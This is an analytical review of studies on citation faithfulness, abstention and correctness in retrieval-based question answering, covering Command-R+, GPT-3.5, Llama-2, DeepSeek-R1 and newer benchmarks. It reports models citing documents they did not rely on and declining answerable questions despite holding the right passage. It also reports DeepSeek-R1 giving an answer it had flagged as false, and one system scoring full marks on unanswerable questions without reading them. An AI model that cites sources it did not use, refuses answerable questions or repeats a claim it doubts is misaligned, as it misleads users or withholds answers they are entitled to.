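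In one case the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The planted document was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with the name "Carl Weathers" added at the end. Command-R+ gave the right answer and cited the Nixon document as one of its three sources.

How often this happened depended on the document. The new answer repeated the original phrase 63% to 70% of the time, and the counts below include only those cases.

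| Document with the added phrase | Times the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited originally | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| Cited originally for a different statement | 290 of 525 (55%) |

The study's headline figure of 57% is therefore the rate for the most tempting kind of planted document, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were unfaithful.

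Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted documents contained enough information to answer the question. Command-R+ produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases when it saw only the planted document, and in at least 30% when it saw the documents it had originally cited. The difference suggests that most planted documents didn't support the claim. But even the second figure is low, which shows how easily the model's answers change when its input does. This makes any test of this kind noisy.

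The experiment gives good evidence that Command-R+ sometimes cites a document because it contains the right words, but weaker evidence that the answer came from memory. In the Apollo Creed case, the model also cited two of the documents it had cited the first time. It may well have taken the name from one of them and then added an unnecessary citation to the Nixon document.

A more direct test is to change the relevant fact in the document. Wallat and colleagues list as a condition of faithful citation that the model should then change its answer or draw on another source. They left this test to future work because they thought it would require a deeper understanding of the model's internal workings. Abbas and colleagues came close to it in their fact-replacement experiment, without looking inside the model. Their estimates of how often models relied on memory are far below 57%, but the two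 studies measured different behavior in different models.

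## Testing a model with relevant, irrelevant and retrieved passages

Adlakha and colleagues tested the four models under three conditions: with the gold passage, with a passage that almost certainly lacked the answer, and with the passages a search system returned. They scored faithfulness by K-Precision in the first and third conditions, and in the second they counted how often each model declined to answer.

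### The gold passage

With the gold passage and the original instruction, average K-Precision was:

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TopiOCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 86.4 |
| Alpaca | 69.4 | 87.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-2 | 69.4 | 75.8 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 81.4 | 69.6 |

Flan-T5 scores higher than GPT-3.5 both on K-Precision and in the students' 2023 labels, but K-Precision greatly exaggerates the gap, probably because GPT-3.5 writes longer answers with more words of its own. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 is 28.5 points behind on K-Precision but less than four points behind in the students' labels, where it averaged 88.5, so its K-Precision score doesn't mean that it made up a third of what it wrote. The gaps are 10.7 and 3.2 points on HotpotQA, and 16.8 and 5.1 on TopiOCQA. K-Precision also puts Alpaca above GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whereas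 the students rated GPT-3.5 higher on all three datasets. The students' samples were small, but the pattern is consistent.

### An irrelevant passage

For the second condition, Adlakha et al. used the first passage after rank 1,000 in the search system's results for each question. The search covers between 5 and 26 million Wikipedia passages, so a passage at that rank is usually still on a related subject. In their example, a question about a Tom Cruise film comes with a passage about a Korean film, and a faithful model should decline to answer.

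In early trials with the original instruction, Flan-T5 and Alpaca never declined to answer. The authors therefore added a sentence telling the model to respond "I don't know" if the answer wasn't in the passages and the model couldn't infer it from them. They also tried this stricter instruction with the gold passage, when declining is a mistake. The table gives the percentage of replies in which each model declined.

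| Model | Natural Questions, irrelevant | Natural Questions, gold | HotpotQA, irrelevant | HotpotQA, gold | TopiOCQA, irrelevant | TopiOCQA, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 92.0 | 24.8 | 77.1 | 1.6 | 40.8 | 7.7 |
| Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4 | 47.4 | 98.2 | 25.5 | 88.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama-2 | 97.8 | 57.8 | 97.7 | 61.5 | 79.1 | 52.4 |

The added sentence had almost no effect on Alpaca. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 usually declined to answer when they should have, but Llama-2 also declined more than half the time when given the right passage. Averaging each model's success rates with the two kinds of passage gives Flan-T5 84% on Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 76%, Llama-2 70% and Alpaca 50%, which is no better than chance. Flan-T5 also leads narrowly on HotpotQA. On TopiOCQA, which it wasn't trained on, it falls to 67%, behind GPT-3.5's 78%.

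The gold-passage figures for Natural Questions probably overstate how often models wrongly decline to answer, because the students judged 11 of the 50 keyword-search passages in the 2023 sample irrelevant. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, a perfect model would decline about 22% of the time. Flan-T5's 24.8% is close to this, and its rates on the other two datasets are far lower. The same correction would lower GPT-3.5's 47.4% to about a third, similar to its rate on TopiOCQA. Irrelevant keyword-search passages can't explain Llama-2's highest rate, which is on HotpotQA, where the gold passages come with the dataset.

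The measure of declining was also rough, because it counted any reply containing "I don't know" or a similar phrase. A reply that called the passage unhelpful and then answered from the model's memory could still be credited with declining. With the gold passage, Llama-2 declined on 75.8% of Natural Questions in the 2023 version of the paper and 57.8% in the final version. The authors warn that they tried few prompts and that different wording could change the results considerably.

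*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a later study from the same research group, repeated the test on a small scale with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The researchers took 100 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o-mini write an irrelevant passage for each. R1 declined to answer 94% of the time and V3 93%.

GPT-3.5 had already reached 98% on this dataset, so it matters more whether the newer models also decline when the passage is good. The study doesn't report that rate, but R1's replies contained the reference answer 70% of the time with a correct passage, so it can have declined on at most about 30% of those questions. R1 used a lot of text to work out that a passage was useless, averaging 1,311 tokens per response, compared with 199 for a correct passage.

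### Retrieved passages

A deployed system rarely has one perfect passage or one useless one. Its search results usually mix the two. For the third condition, the authors used versions of Dense Passage Retrieval, which turns the question and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the question's. They ran each model with both instructions. GPT-3.5's results on Natural Questions show what the added sentence did:

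| GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions | Original instruction | With the "I don't know" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 57.98 | 34.10 |
| K-Precision | 81.50 | 96.27 |
| Declined although the gold passage was present | 2.18% | 39.01% |

Recall, which the study uses to measure correctness, is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. It fell by about two fifths. The model may have produced some of the lost answers from memory when the search had failed, and the instruction requires it to decline in those cases. But the instruction doesn't justify the 39% of cases in which the model declined with the gold passage present.

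K-Precision rose partly because of how Adlakha and colleagues scored replies such as "I don't know." They counted these replies as faithful, although plain word overlap would score them near zero. A model could therefore get a perfect faithfulness score by declining every question.

The published figures nevertheless suggest that the remaining answers also stayed closer to the passages. A reply of "I don't know" adds almost nothing to Recall, so a Recall of 34.10 means GPT-3.5 answered at least 34% of the questions. Even if it declined all the others and each of those replies scored 100, its actual answers would have had to average about 89, up from 81.50, for the overall K-Precision to reach 96.27. If it declined less often, that average would have had to be higher. The instruction may have made GPT-3.5 more careful, or GPT-3.5 may have declined mainly on questions where it would otherwise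 have strayed from the text.

Scores from different conditions are hard to compare. With the original instruction, GPT-3.5's K-Precision on Natural Questions was 65.5 with the gold passage and 81.5 with retrieved passages. The noisier retrieved passages probably raised the score by offering more words to match, not by making the model more faithful.

### Does correctness come at the expense of faithfulness?

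Adlakha and colleagues conclude that the models show a trade-off, with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 better at correctness and Flan-T5 better at faithfulness. Their evidence on correctness is the models' Recall when given retrieved passages and the original instruction. The comparison includes FiD, a much smaller question-answering model trained separately on each dataset.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TopiOCQA |
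|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 59.28 | 69.75 | 61.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.98 | 66.77 | 67.39 |
| FiD | 54.45 | 60.55 | 61.64 |
| Flan-T5 | 54.03 | 71.28 | 52.54 |
| Alpaca | 48.82 | 57.53 | 43.37 |

GPT-3.5 beat the specialized model on all three datasets without any training examples in its prompt, a notable result in 2023. The evidence for a trade-off between Recall and K-Precision is less clear. On Natural Questions and TopiOCQA, Flan-T5 has the highest K-Precision and a lower Recall than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, which fits a trade-off. On HotpotQA it leads on both measures, although it had trained on HotpotQA questions. Alpaca has the lowest Recall on every dataset without being much more faithful, except on HotpotQA. On TopiOCQA, GPT-3.5 beats Alpaca and Llama-2 on both measures.

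Answer length could produce much of this pattern by itself. Adding words to an answer can raise its Recall but never lower it, while any added word that isn't in the passage lowers K-Precision. If a terse model and a wordy one were equally correct and faithful, the wordy one would therefore seem better on Recall and the terse one better on K-Precision. The models' answers differ greatly in length. Flan-T5's answers to Natural Questions matched the reference exactly 41% of the time, and GPT-3.5's only 1.4% of the time, because GPT-3.5 usually wrote a full sentence around the answer.

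The two scores also come from different answers, since the authors measured Recall with retrieved passages and K-Precision with gold passages. The same is true of the human labels, and the final paper doesn't report how many answers were correct but unfaithful. The students marked 85.3% of answers as fully supported, so any trade-off affects a minority of answers. The results do show that a high correctness score doesn't guarantee faithfulness, so it makes sense to measure both.

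Newer models don't show a general trade-off either. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, put 15 models through four tests developed at Google. Two of the tests roughly correspond to correctness and faithfulness. In Search, a model answers difficult factual questions with the help of a search engine. In Grounding, it gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens with an instruction to answer only from that document, and two LLM judges check its response. A response fails if a judge finds a single unsupported claim, or if it is too vague to meet the request. These are the results for seven of the models:

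| Model | Grounding | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 |

OpenAI's o3 fits the 2024 description, with good answers and poor grounding, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro do well on both tests. Across all 15 models the correlation between the two scores is slightly positive, at about 0.18, so a model's score on one test barely predicts its score on the other. The Grounding scores are approximate. On 320 responses that people had labelled, the average of each judge's success rates on grounded and ungrounded responses is about 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for GPT-5. The companies have released stronger models since this table appeared in December 2025.

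Correctness and faithfulness conflict when the passage is false. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested this directly, again with 100 questions and passages written by GPT-4o-mini. Both DeepSeek models gave the false passage's answer 78% of the time. In one case, the passage stated that the Arctic Circle crosses mainland Norway at Oslo. R1's chain of thought placed Oslo at about 60 degrees north, far south of the circle, and flagged a possible error in the passage. It then concluded that the answer had to follow the text, and the final answer was just "Oslo".

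That answer is perfectly faithful by Adlakha and colleagues' definition, but it would mislead anyone who saw only the answer. They count control over answers through the documents as a benefit of faithfulness, but errors in the documents also get into the answers. An answer that gave the passage's claim and mentioned the doubt would serve the user better, but it would score lower on K-Precision because of the extra words.

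### Unanswerable questions in newer benchmarks

The older models' most obvious weakness was failing to decline when they should, and this has improved unevenly. For *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal and colleagues tested 13 models with downloadable weights on 666 conversations, instructing the models to say so if the documents contained no answer. Most still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did better on the unanswerable questions because they often declined. The researchers call this a stark improvement over results on their earlier benchmark, where no model handled such questions well.

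All 13 models scored lower for faithfulness with retrieved passages than with passages chosen by people. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of them, fell from 0.65 to 0.59 on the RAGAS measure. With the chosen passages, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.47 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.63, although the two had scored almost the same in the Montreal group's test. Every model did badly on questions too vague to have a single answer. The right response is to ask what the user means, but the models tended to pick a plausible meaning and answer that.

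IBM's researchers also ran a public competition on such conversations, as Task 8 of the annual SemEval series in 2026. In one part, systems answered 507 questions from supplied passages and were ranked by the harmonic mean of three scores for faithfulness and answer quality. As a guide to what to expect, IBM's *MTRAGEval* page listed GPT-4o's score on the earlier benchmark's questions, which was 0.60. The winning entry scored 0.7827, ahead of 25 other teams. The strongest baseline, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.6390.

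*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, in which seven models, among them Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GLM-4.6, each wrote an answer. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer for faithfulness, and the system submitted the highest-rated one. In the team's own scoring, the system got 0.98 for faithfulness and 0.82 overall. The organizers' judges gave it 0.93 and 0.78. Some drop is to be expected, because the team's scoring also used GPT-4o-mini, which had picked the answers.

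Choosing the most faithful answer raised the score on answerable questions only slightly, from 0.782 for GLM-4.6 alone to 0.785. On vague questions, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.381 to 0.367. According to the team, this was because the judge sometimes chose a confident answer over a request for clarification.

The competition was a poor test of abstention because, as Bondarenko and colleagues point out, all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. Their system replied "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, and got full marks on those questions without reading anything. They argue that this advantage doesn't explain their win because they also led on answerable questions, but a lead of 0.003 is weak evidence for that. In real use, a search system nearly always returns some text, so the model has to detect when that text doesn't help. Bondarenko and colleagues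 recommend adding irrelevant passages to future unanswerable questions, much as the Montreal study did in 2023 with passages ranked below 1,000.
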